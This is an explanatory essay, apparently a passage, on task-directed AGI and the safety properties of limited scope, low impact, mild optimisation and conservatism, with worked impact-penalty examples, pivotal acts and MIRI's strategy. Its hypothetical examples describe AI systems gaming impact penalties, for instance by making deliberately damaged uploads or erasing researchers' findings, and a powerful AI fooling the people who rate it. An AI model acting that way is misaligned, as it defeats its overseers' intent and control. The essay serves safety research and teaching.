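# Task-directed AGI: where low impact, mild optimisation and conservatism conflict with getting the task done

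## What a task-directed AGI is and which safety properties it is meant to have

A task-directed AGI, or task AGI, is a proposed advanced AI that carries out a series of limited jobs for its users and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason and act across at least as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Users might ask a task AGI to build houses or find a cure for a disease, and it would do the job, stop, and wait for the next instruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea from about 2015. They hoped such a system would be easier to make safe than one that decides for itself what the world needs.

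Proponents of task-directed AGI wanted it to have four properties. It should have goals it can finish (limited scope), change little beyond what the task requires (low impact), settle for a good enough plan (mild optimisation), and stay close to examples that people have already approved (conservatism). The proponents knew from the start that each property would make the AGI less useful.

### Genies and sovereigns

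The idea of a task-directed AGI builds on the distinction between a "genie" and a "sovereign" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. A task AGI is a genie in this sense. Yudkowsky's pages first used "genie" and later switched to "task-based AGI", according to the revision history on LessWrong.

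Bostrom thought the difference between the two was small. Each could more or less emulate the other, so he treated them as different approaches to controlling an AI and did not expect them to differ in what they could ultimately do.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave examples of what does and does not count as a task in her 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. "Build a million houses" and "cure cancer" are tasks, so a task can be limited and still be large. An instruction to learn human values and then do whatever people would approve of on reflection is not a task, because it has no concrete goal in the world. People would still have to help with a task, for instance by spelling out what counts as a good house, but Taylor wanted the AI to do most of the intellectual labour.

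### Why proponents expected it to be easier to make safe

Yudkowsky's main page on the subject, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, gives several reasons. A task AGI can ask its users questions before and during a job, at least where it recognises that something is ambiguous. Its jobs also end, whereas a sovereign's project continues indefinitely. Finally, explaining a job such as "cure cancer, without killing the patients or causing other side effects" to a machine would be hard, but presumably easier than explaining the whole of human values.

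Developers could also limit a task AGI's powers, since it needs only enough ability for the task at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky writes that this lets developers avoid running a dangerous search, so they never have to guarantee that it returns a safe answer. He warns that limiting an AGI is harder than it looks, because more knowledge and resources help with almost any goal. The incentive to acquire them would therefore appear throughout the system, and developers would have to remove it everywhere.

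Yudkowsky wrote that moving from a sovereign to a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also named moral hazard as a drawback. People using a powerful system that does what they ask will face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas with a sovereign, the temptation is mainly for its builders during development. An earlier version of the page also warned that the reduction in difficulty might be illusory.

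Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, held a similar view and argued for it with Yudkowsky in the page's comments. He doubted that an AI could carry out instructions safely without being good at predicting what its user would regard as harm. If it can make such predictions, he argued, having it wait for actual instructions adds little safety and has major drawbacks. Yudkowsky answered that "avoid needless effects, and tell me about the large ones" is probably much easier to specify than human values in full. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a task-directed AGI. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

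Both men were arguing from judgement about systems that nobody had built, and the exchange didn't settle the question. It is an important question because the four properties make an AGI less useful and, if Christiano is right, provide less safety than their proponents supposed.

### How a modest goal becomes an endless one

The properties respond to a particular picture of how an advanced AI chooses what to do. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent with a scoring rule, its utility function, that gives every possible outcome a number. For each plan it could follow, the agent multiplies the score of each outcome by the probability that the plan leads there, and adds up the results:

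$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{plan}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

This can cause harm even when the goal is modest. Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the problem with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom's program scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns no extra points. If the program assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full, the broom will still fetch another bucket, because that might raise the probability slightly in case there is a leak or the water has to stand a little above the brim.

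The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's standard example, painting a car pink. The AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. Plan A is to paint one car, which has a 0.999 chance of success. Plan B is to paint the car, post guards around it and paint every other car in the city as a backup, which has a 0.9999 chance. Plan B's expected score is 0.0009 higher. The scoring rule doesn't count the guards, the extra paint or the other owners' annoyance, so a maximiser chooses B. Even then, a careful reasoner wouldn't be certain that a car is pink, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Some more laborious plan can therefore always score slightly higher.

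### The four properties

*Limited scope* is a property of the goal. LessWrong's *Task goal* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition. "Paint one car pink" also fails when given to a maximiser, for the reason just given. One repair is to set a threshold, such as accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of leaving a car pink. An agent that follows such a rule is called a satisficer. It treats a 96% plan and a 99.99% plan as equally acceptable, so it has no reason to keep looking for a better one.

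The threshold allows the AI to choose a modest plan but doesn't rule out an extreme one, because a plan that buries the continent in pink cars also has more than a 95% chance of producing one. Developers would also have to check the AI's inner workings, since a component that tries to minimise memory use has an open-ended goal even if the system as a whole does not.

A *low-impact* agent avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. To paint a car pink, it would use ordinary paint rather than microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the car is done. This is attractive because "large" may be a simpler idea than "bad". A list of bad effects depends on human values in all their detail, and one omission could be fatal. The usual approach is an impact penalty, a deduction from the AI's score that grows with the difference between the world it brings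 about and a baseline, such as the world in which it did nothing. Alignment Forum's *Low impact*, another of Yudkowsky's pages, says that nobody yet knew how to define "large" precisely. Some large effects are also intended, such as the owner noticing that the car is pink.

*Mild optimisation* limits how hard the AI searches for a better plan. Asked for one pink car, a mild optimiser finds a decent way to paint it, paints it and stops. In the words of Arbital's *Mild optimization*, it has no drive to "max out the twentieth decimal place" of its score. Low impact doesn't limit the search in this way. A low-impact agent might search with all its power for ways to reduce its impact to zero, and such a powerful search is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure. Mildness reduces some of this risk, but it isn't enough on its own, because a plan that takes little effort can still be disastrous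 if disaster is easy to cause. Defining mildness formally remained an open problem. One candidate, Taylor's quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions.

*Conservatism* means staying near what people have already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a teacher who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits the data and is simple, but it also lets in −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and lets in far less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" lets in nothing new, but it is closer to a copy of the list than a simple rule. A conservative concept is both simple and narrow, like the second rule.

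The practical version is the burrito problem. Developers show an AI five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and ask it to make another burrito. If it has learned the simplest rule that separates the two groups, a burrito laced with botulinum toxin may count, because none of the counterexamples happened to be poisonous. Adding a burrito with that toxin to the counterexamples only helps with that poison, and ricin would need its own counterexample. A narrow concept built around the five good burritos would exclude all such cases, even if nobody had thought of them. It still has to be wide enough to include a sixth burrito that isn't identical, molecule for molecule, to one of the first five. Yudkowsky wanted the same caution in the choice of methods, so that the AI would buy ingredients and cook them before it resorted to nanotechnology.

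He wanted all of these together because he expected each to have holes. Suppose the impact measure has a loophole, and the AI plans to turn all the matter in reach into pink cars. Some step of that plan, such as taking stars apart for materials, will look nothing like any step people have approved, so conservatism could stop the plan there. Arbital's advice is to try to make each part safe by itself, then assume that it has a flaw and design the rest accordingly.

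### From the Arbital pages to the 2016 agenda

Yudkowsky set most of this out in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, an online reference site whose AI pages LessWrong and the Alignment Forum now host. In March 2016, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reported that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on the subject. Yudkowsky defined a safe task AGI as one that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AGI is meant to *just* paint the cars, and he listed ways it could fail, such as filling the future with tiny pink cars, painting everything pink in case it might be a car, or painting the cars white and shining pink light on them because white paint is cheaper.

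In a post by Taylor in May, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme aimed at machine learning. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the institute's team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. Those three and Yudkowsky wrote the programme's founding document, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which appeared in July. It describes eight research problems, including impact measures, mild optimisation and conservative concepts. Taylor said in her talk that the agenda assumed task-directed AGI was a good idea, and that she was not confident of this but thought it plausible enough to deserve attention.

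### What the agenda says about usefulness

The agenda opens with the example of a team that wants an AI to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would approve a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not one to spread robotic laboratories that work fast and do great damage to the biosphere. The AI is therefore meant to find a cure without drastic measures, and it fails if it avoids those measures by finding no cure.

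Each of the three problems comes with a similar condition. For impact measures, the example is an AI building a house for a homeless family. It should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, which would be a large side effect, but the house should improve the family's economic situation, which is also a large effect. Taylor and colleagues therefore reject a rule against all large effects. They want a rule that penalises unnecessary effects and spares intended ones, but they did not have one.

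Mild optimisation, as the paper describes it, means looking for plans that are "clever enough" but not "maximally clever". How clever is enough depends on the task, and the paper offers no way to measure it. It also notes that many existing AI systems were mild only because they lacked the ability to be anything else, which would change as they improved. The paper's introduction calls it "a feature, not a bug" that learning systems can find solutions their programmers would never have thought of. This is in some tension with mild optimisation, because the same capacity lets systems find loopholes.

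A thought experiment about conservative concepts uses 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 scans of other things. A concept that is too simple allows absurdly tiny screwdrivers, which may be cheaper to make. One that is too narrow accepts only the 10,000 originals, and since the AI can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it reports that it can't make a screwdriver. A concept between these two yields a fairly average screwdriver. In MIRI's version of her talk, Taylor preferred a conservative system that might turn down perfectly good sandwiches to one that might accept a toxic one.

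The authors also consider a method unsatisfactory if it works in theory but needs too many resources to be practical, or if it works today but would predictably fail on more capable systems. Taylor added that a safe system should ideally need at most slightly more computing power than its unsafe competitors.

Whether the properties can meet that standard depends on which plans they remove. Suppose an AI has a thousand candidate plans for curing a disease, ten of which would work, and the safety properties together rule out 900. If the working plans are no more likely to be ruled out than the others, about one of the ten survives on average, and there is roughly a one in three chance that none does. This hardly matters for painting a car, because nearly every ordinary plan works. But for a disease nobody has been able to cure, people have already tried the small, familiar and easily found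 plans. The plans that work may then mostly be ones that have large effects, take a hard search to find, or resemble nothing anyone has approved, which are the plans the safety properties would remove.

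## Why a useful task may have to change the world

Proponents of task-directed AGI wanted the first one to remove or greatly reduce the danger from AGIs built later. They expected that soon after one group built an AGI, others would build their own, and that one of these would eventually kill everybody. Curing cancer is a stock example of a job for a task-directed AGI, but an AGI that did only that would not be useful enough by their standard, because the danger would remain.

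Yudkowsky called such a job a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately demanding, because people can argue that almost anything affects the far future. The article illustrates it with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Changing the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither would dealing the cards 1% more slowly. A delay of a few years counts only if somebody has a plan for ending the danger in that time. Arbital's article acknowledges that nobody can put solid numbers on such things, so deciding what is pivotal requires judgement.

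### From a painted rock to fifty uploaded researchers

It is easy to make something perfectly safe that can't perform a pivotal act. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. (One could use the rock to smash the case of a hostile superintelligence, but Arbital treats that as the kind of strained argument the definition is meant to exclude.)

A more capable example is an AI that can only output proofs of theorems its users have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof against the standard axioms of set theory and then discards it, so the users learn only that the theorem is provable. This AI has almost no way to do harm, but Arbital identifies no theorem that would save the world if people merely learned it was provable. The device would advance mathematics, which might help safety research a little, as many other things would. Arbital adds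 that MIRI would make the device a high priority if anybody thought of a decisive use for it.

Arbital's example of an AI that would qualify is a genie that can build molecular nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in detail. Its users ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they use it to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would have about 27 years to think for each day outside. They would still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they might fail. Arbital counts the upload as pivotal anyway, because the researchers could check their work at leisure instead of racing everybody else at equal speed.

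The pivotal act thus set a minimum for how useful the AGI had to be. Yudkowsky advised finding the sufficient acts and choosing the one that required the least dangerous thinking from the AGI. Developers could make the AGI as limited, mild and conservative as they liked, provided it could still perform that act.

### What a low-impact AGI would do with such a task

An impact penalty conflicts with this minimum almost by definition. Suppose impact is measured against a baseline world in which nobody switched the AGI on, and suppose the proponents are right that everyone in that world dies. If the AGI succeeds, billions of people survive who would otherwise have died. Few differences from the baseline could be larger, and a simple penalty would count this whole difference against the AGI.

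In an invented example, suppose the AGI earns 100 points for uploading the researchers and loses 1,000 points multiplied by the probability that its plan saves the future. Good uploads have a 90% chance of leading to a solution, so they score 100 − 900 = −800. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AGI would prefer this to making good uploads. Slightly damaged uploads that meet the wording of the request but have only a 5% chance of finding a solution would score higher still, at 100 − 50 = 50. The AGI might also make good uploads, collect its points, and then erase the researchers' findings to bring the world back towards the baseline. An exemption for effects the users intend would prevent this, if somebody could define it.

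Measuring impact differently doesn't obviously help. The computers running the uploads might fit in one building, so a penalty on immediate physical changes could permit the plan, but it would also permit the AGI to design a plague inside a building.

### The strawberry problem

A pivotal act requires great power and has a great effect. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem also requires great power, but its intended effect is small. The AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, though not necessarily the molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else.

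Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent new technology, presumably something like nanotechnology. Soares explained the purpose of each part of the problem in 2022. Copying the strawberry requires a capable AI. If the AI makes a strawberry when it could have made something else, its developers have shown they can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down. An AI that passed would have much of the power needed for a pivotal act, and its developers would know they could limit what it did with that power.

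Critics found the strawberry problem unnatural. The atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere, and inventing the technology also changes the world, so it isn't clear what "nothing else" excludes. One critic suspected that even an AI with good values would fail, because it would have to stand by while 1.8 people died every second. This objection is stronger if the problem is meant to test for good values than if it is meant to test a task AGI, which is supposed to leave other problems alone until somebody asks. But it does suggest that an AI could be safe and very useful and still fail the test.

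### Yudkowsky's case that no weak act would do

All of this matters less if a modest action would remove the danger. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that no modest action would. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which AI runs, are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leader builds only a harmless system, that won't stop the others.

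Somebody would therefore have to use an AGI for something forceful. His example was burning all the GPUs in the world, which he said he didn't advocate. He used it as a slight overestimate of the power required, and because he believed that every act that would work was too drastic for mainstream politics.

Yudkowsky also gave a general reason why a weak pivotal act could not exist. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out such an act, people could already do it without AI. They can't, because others about as strong as they are would resist. An AGI that could overcome this resistance could also kill everyone, and only its design would prevent that, much as only working controls keep a reactor core from melting down. He therefore set a low standard of safety and would accept an AGI that did a pivotal piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

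This reasoning leaves out systems that are no smarter than people but much faster and cheaper. A million copies of a competent programmer could fix a lot of insecure software that people don't have time to fix, without needing to understand nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought that milder proposals, such as using a chatbot to improve public debate, might do some good but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He may be right about each proposal he considered, but that doesn't show that no milder proposal would work, which is what he claimed.

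### Critch's alternative of many smaller acts

Andrew Critch, who had helped to write MIRI's 2016 agenda, agreed that an act of this kind could not be safe and concluded that nobody should plan one. He instead wanted a pivotal outcome that many institutions reach together, as he explained in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what Critch called a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

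Critch objected to the single act mainly because of what happens before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals, who then rush to carry out an act of their own first. It also has to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its head would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. A process with many participants can proceed piece by piece and causes less alarm. Critch accepted that it would need a lot of coordination, and he did not predict that it would succeed.

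Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that any system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated enough for a rogue AI to hack.

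Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, so these replies don't address his point about who should act. They show that dividing the work doesn't reduce its total effect. A network that can shut down computers across the world would be a vast change to the world, whoever builds it. Dividing the work could still help with a task AGI, because each system would have a smaller job, such as proving that one program is secure, and developers could limit it more tightly.

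People also disagree about whether one decisive event is needed. One critic of the concept compared AI with a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe mainly through many layers of defence. A defender replied that AGI is new and has its own dynamics, so experience with other complex systems is weak evidence. If so, experience with those systems can't show that a single act is necessary either, and the case for one has to rest on forecasts such as Yudkowsky's.

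### Bensinger's case for limited AI under time pressure

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, defended limited AI by comparing it with a more ambitious alternative, an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer, and then acts on the answer. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Bensinger granted that a task AGI might be harder to build than CEV. But he didn't believe anyone could get CEV working in the first AGI systems, within a few months or years of learning how to build them and before somebody else destroyed the world. He also thought a rushed attempt that was only 95% correct would be much more dangerous with CEV, because it risked creating suffering on a vast scale.

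The limited AI Bensinger had in mind would be only slightly better than people at reasoning, would think only about a particular five cubic feet of space, and would want to build one particular machine there. Somebody objected that an AI building nanotechnology in a small cube and ignoring everything outside might release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger answered that people can foresee and contain waste, since nothing is steering it towards harm, and they could put the cube in Antarctica. An AI that thought about the wider world would worry him far more, because it might work around the precautions. He had a hunch that being able to build the limited AI would be more than 80% of the way to saving the world, but he knew of no line of research that would lead to one.

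Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that the modest task was the simpler one. She argued that what an agent wants may have a short mathematical description, whereas "undesirable side effects" contains much hidden complexity. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty lies in learning what people want from data gathered while an AI is still weak, then relying on the result once the AI is powerful enough to fool the people who rate it. Another participant said that nobody could define limited impact without a lot of information about human values, which is close to what Christiano had told Yudkowsky years before. Bensinger's proposal partly avoids this objection because it limits what the AI thinks about instead of trying to measure which changes matter. But the AI still needs a description of the machine, and the method for limiting its thoughts doesn't exist.

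### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as something valuable but not pivotal. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

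In his 2014 book, Bostrom illustrated side effects with an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls. The real proof arrived as a set of files. It was worth having because many mathematical results depended on the hypothesis being true, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* explains. The proof has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

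People can therefore fail at a task for 167 years even though it has a solution with few direct side effects. This counts against any general claim that hard problems need high-impact solutions. It is less reassuring about mild optimisation and conservatism, because the solution was hard to find and unfamiliar. Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes combining two quite different ideas, one of them new. Alpöge guided the work to the right setting, and Claude then went far ahead of him.

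Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. A proof is a text, and once a computer has checked it, the user has what they asked for. People who want a new drug have to test it on patients, manufacture it and distribute it, so the task requires effects on the world. The proof had little effect on the world because the task required little, so it is no evidence that an impact penalty would work.

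Yudkowsky had allowed for a result like this in 2021, when he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a relatively shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search. If proving theorems could save the world, he said, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he saw no significant overlap between producing such a proof and solving the alignment problem. The Riemann proof doesn't stop other developers, so it doesn't refute his claim about weak acts.

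Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. In a reaction that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, the largest effects will come from other uses of the system that found the proof, and a penalty on the side effects of the proof alone would miss them.

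### MIRI's turn from pivotal acts to a halt

Bensinger's argument depended on a deadline, which MIRI has since tried to remove. In 2022 a MIRI staff member still recommended that the groups building the most advanced AI aim for whichever sufficient pivotal act was easiest to align. Another participant in the discussion objected that such an act requires very good judgement, and that these groups had shown bad judgement by building the technology at all.

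In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy and began to seek an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It explained that better public discussion had made government action seem more likely. Yudkowsky had mentioned a halt in *AGI Ruin* only as an exception, writing that restraint by the big developers would merely buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

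By 2025 MIRI was comparing a halt with other courses governments might take. One of the four courses in its *Summary* of that work is a national project in which the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. This comes close to a pivotal act by a single government. MIRI's researchers judged that this and every other course except international work towards a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. MIRI told donors that its governance strategy for 2025 was mainly to work out how to stop the development of superintelligence, from broad plans down to the details.

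The position was the same in 2026. In May, MIRI (2026) wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome would be catastrophe. That includes a developer who wants the AI for a pivotal act. MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), describes continuing work to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed, including an article that called on the US government to lead the halt.

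MIRI therefore now advises against attempting a pivotal act with an AGI built by present methods. It still aims to end the danger, but through governments. Like Critch's process, this plan needs many institutions. It also resembles a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, which Arbital had classed as borderline pivotal. If a halt held until people knew how to build a task AGI safely, the AGI would no longer have to save the world to be worth building. Its users could start with tasks whose intended effects are small. The conflict with low impact would return when they asked for something like a cure for cancer, which is meant to change how long millions of people live.

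## How heavily to penalise impact

An AI with an impact penalty has to weigh the task against the side effects, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that the AI should maximise

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u is its score for the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the weight of the penalty. With μ at zero the AI ignores its side effects. With a very large μ it avoids impact at any cost to the task.

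The task score needs an upper limit, and the AI should be able to get close to it easily. If the AI earned a point for every paperclip, it could always offset a larger impact penalty by making more paperclips. With a limit of 1, even the most drastic plan can gain at most 1 point from the task. Armstrong and Levinstein set no upper limit on the impact penalty, R, so that more impact always means a larger penalty.

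### Twenty billion questions

Every action moves atoms all over the universe a little, so a useful R has to ignore most changes. One of the measures that Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, under the name "twenty billion questions", describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then compares two predictions of these variables, one for the world in which it is switched on (X) and one for the world in which it never was (¬X):

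$$R = \max_{V} \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|$$

V is a combination of values for all the variables. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such combination.

The AI works with its own estimates of the variables, so nobody has to measure the air pressure in Dhaka. The variables don't have to be important. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that with enough of them, an AI could not gain great power without changing some. They excluded variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use would be acceptable if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

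Taken literally, the formula can miss a large impact. With billions of variables, each combination is extremely improbable. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a million different ones are equally likely with it. Every possible future has changed, but no probability has moved by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. The formula works better against an AI that steers the world towards one outcome, because the probability of that outcome rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and adding up all the differences would catch the case with a million combinations.

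### Lowering the weight until the AI acts

Nobody knows in advance what μ should be. Armstrong and Levinstein describe and then criticise the obvious procedure, which is to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually until the AI takes some action that improves its task score.

In this invented example, an AI can do nothing, carry out a careful plan that achieves most of the task, or carry out a drastic plan that achieves all of it. R is the largest change in probability, in percentage points. The last row shows the drastic plan again, but with its impact measured incorrectly.

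| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 0.10 | U at μ = 0.07 | U at μ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.9 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 12 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Drastic plan, impact underrated | 1 | 10.5 | −0.05 | 0.265 | 0.685 |

With correct measurements, the careful plan beats doing nothing when 0.9 − 10μ > 0, so μ must be below 0.09. It beats the drastic plan when 0.9 − 10μ > 1 − 12μ, so μ must be above 0.05. The developers therefore have to stop at a μ between 0.05 and 0.09.

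Armstrong and Levinstein's first objection is that this range may be very narrow, and that developers don't know how quickly to lower μ. They might lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the whole safe range on the next step. In the example, developers who start at 1,000 and divide by ten each time go from 0.1, where the AI does nothing, to 0.01, where it chooses the drastic plan.

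Smaller steps solve that problem only if a safe range exists. Suppose the measure scores the drastic plan's impact too low, at 10.5 instead of 12. The drastic plan then beats doing nothing once μ falls below about 0.095, but the careful plan does so only below 0.09. The AI therefore goes directly from inaction to the drastic plan, however small the steps.

As μ is lowered, the first plan to beat inaction is the one with the highest task score per unit of measured impact. The careful plan scores 0.09 per unit, while the drastic plan scores 0.083 with the correct measurement and 0.095 with the wrong one. The drastic plan overtakes the careful one if its impact is measured at less than 11.1, an error of about 7%. A capable AI would also consider a great many drastic plans, and underestimating the impact of just one of them could be enough to put it ahead.

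Armstrong and Levinstein thought their second objection more serious. In many cases an AI may be unable to do anything useful with a low impact, because the news that it has done something may itself change the world. People would report and comment on it, and it might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. There would then be no safe value of μ, and the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

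In the worked example, such an unavoidable impact also favours the drastic plan. Suppose the news adds 50 points to the impact of any action, so that the careful plan has an impact of 60 and the drastic plan 62. The careful plan now scores 0.0150 per point of impact and the drastic plan 0.0161, so the drastic plan again comes first. Its 2 extra points of impact matter little next to the 50 that any action adds. Any addition above 8 points is enough to put the drastic plan first.

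A fixed ceiling on impact avoids part of this problem. An AI told to get the best task score with R no higher than 10.2 would choose the careful plan even when the measure gives the drastic plan 10.5. But the developers would have to know to set the ceiling between 10 and 10.5, and they know this no better than they know μ.

Naiff and Goel (2023) added in their review, *Low-impact agency*, that a safe range might be unstable, and that people might not notice when they leave it. The AI may foresee long-term effects that its developers do not, so a plan that looks safe to them could already be outside the range. Naiff and Goel suggested borrowing a rule from economics, where investors reject an investment if another offers the same return for less risk. An AI would likewise reject a plan if another achieved as much with less impact. This rule removes wasteful plans, but it removes neither plan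 in the example above, because the drastic plan achieves slightly more than the careful one.

### Penalties with no upper limit

A penalty can also fail by growing too large. Arbital's page on low impact describes an impact penalty written as a fraction, X/Y. Yudkowsky objected that Y could be very close to zero in some imaginable universes, which would make the penalty almost infinite. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller.

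Suppose the task is worth 1 point, and the AI can imagine a scenario with a probability of one in a million and a penalty of a billion points. The scenario lowers its expected score by 1,000 points. Reducing the probability by a tenth is worth 100 points, so the AI would prioritise that over the task. Dividing μ by a million would fix this case, but there may be another scenario with a probability of one in a billion and a penalty of a billion billion. If penalties keep growing faster than probabilities shrink, some less likely scenario will outweigh the task at any μ above zero. The page therefore advises against letting the penalty grow faster than the probability falls.

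Testing might not reveal the fault, because a weak AI may never think of such remote scenarios. Developers could find a μ at which it behaves well, but a more capable version with the same μ could abandon its tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein's probability measure avoids this, because no probability can change by more than 100 percentage points. But if R has a limit, further damage adds no penalty once a plan has reached it. The Arbital page gives the example of the weather, which is so sensitive that almost any action eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere. If a measure gives every action the maximum penalty for this, the penalty doesn't affect which action the AI chooses, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid deliberately causing a hurricane.

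### Relative reachability

Two later measures count the options that an action closes off or opens up. Researchers at DeepMind developed the earlier one for agents that learn from rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that would stop an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room but allow it to break eggs for an omelette. At each step, their agent receives

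$$r - \beta \, d(s; s')$$

where r is the reward for the task, β is the weight (the same thing as μ), and d measures how far the current state of the world, s, is from a baseline state, s′. A well-chosen β makes the penalty larger than the small gain from walking through the vase and smaller than the large gain from making the omelette.

To define d, they first gave every pair of states a reachability, ρ(x; y), which says how easily the agent can get from x to y:

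$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

N is the number of steps the agent needs if it behaves according to π, and γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, about 0.37 if y is a hundred steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states in the set of possible states, 𝒮:

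$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

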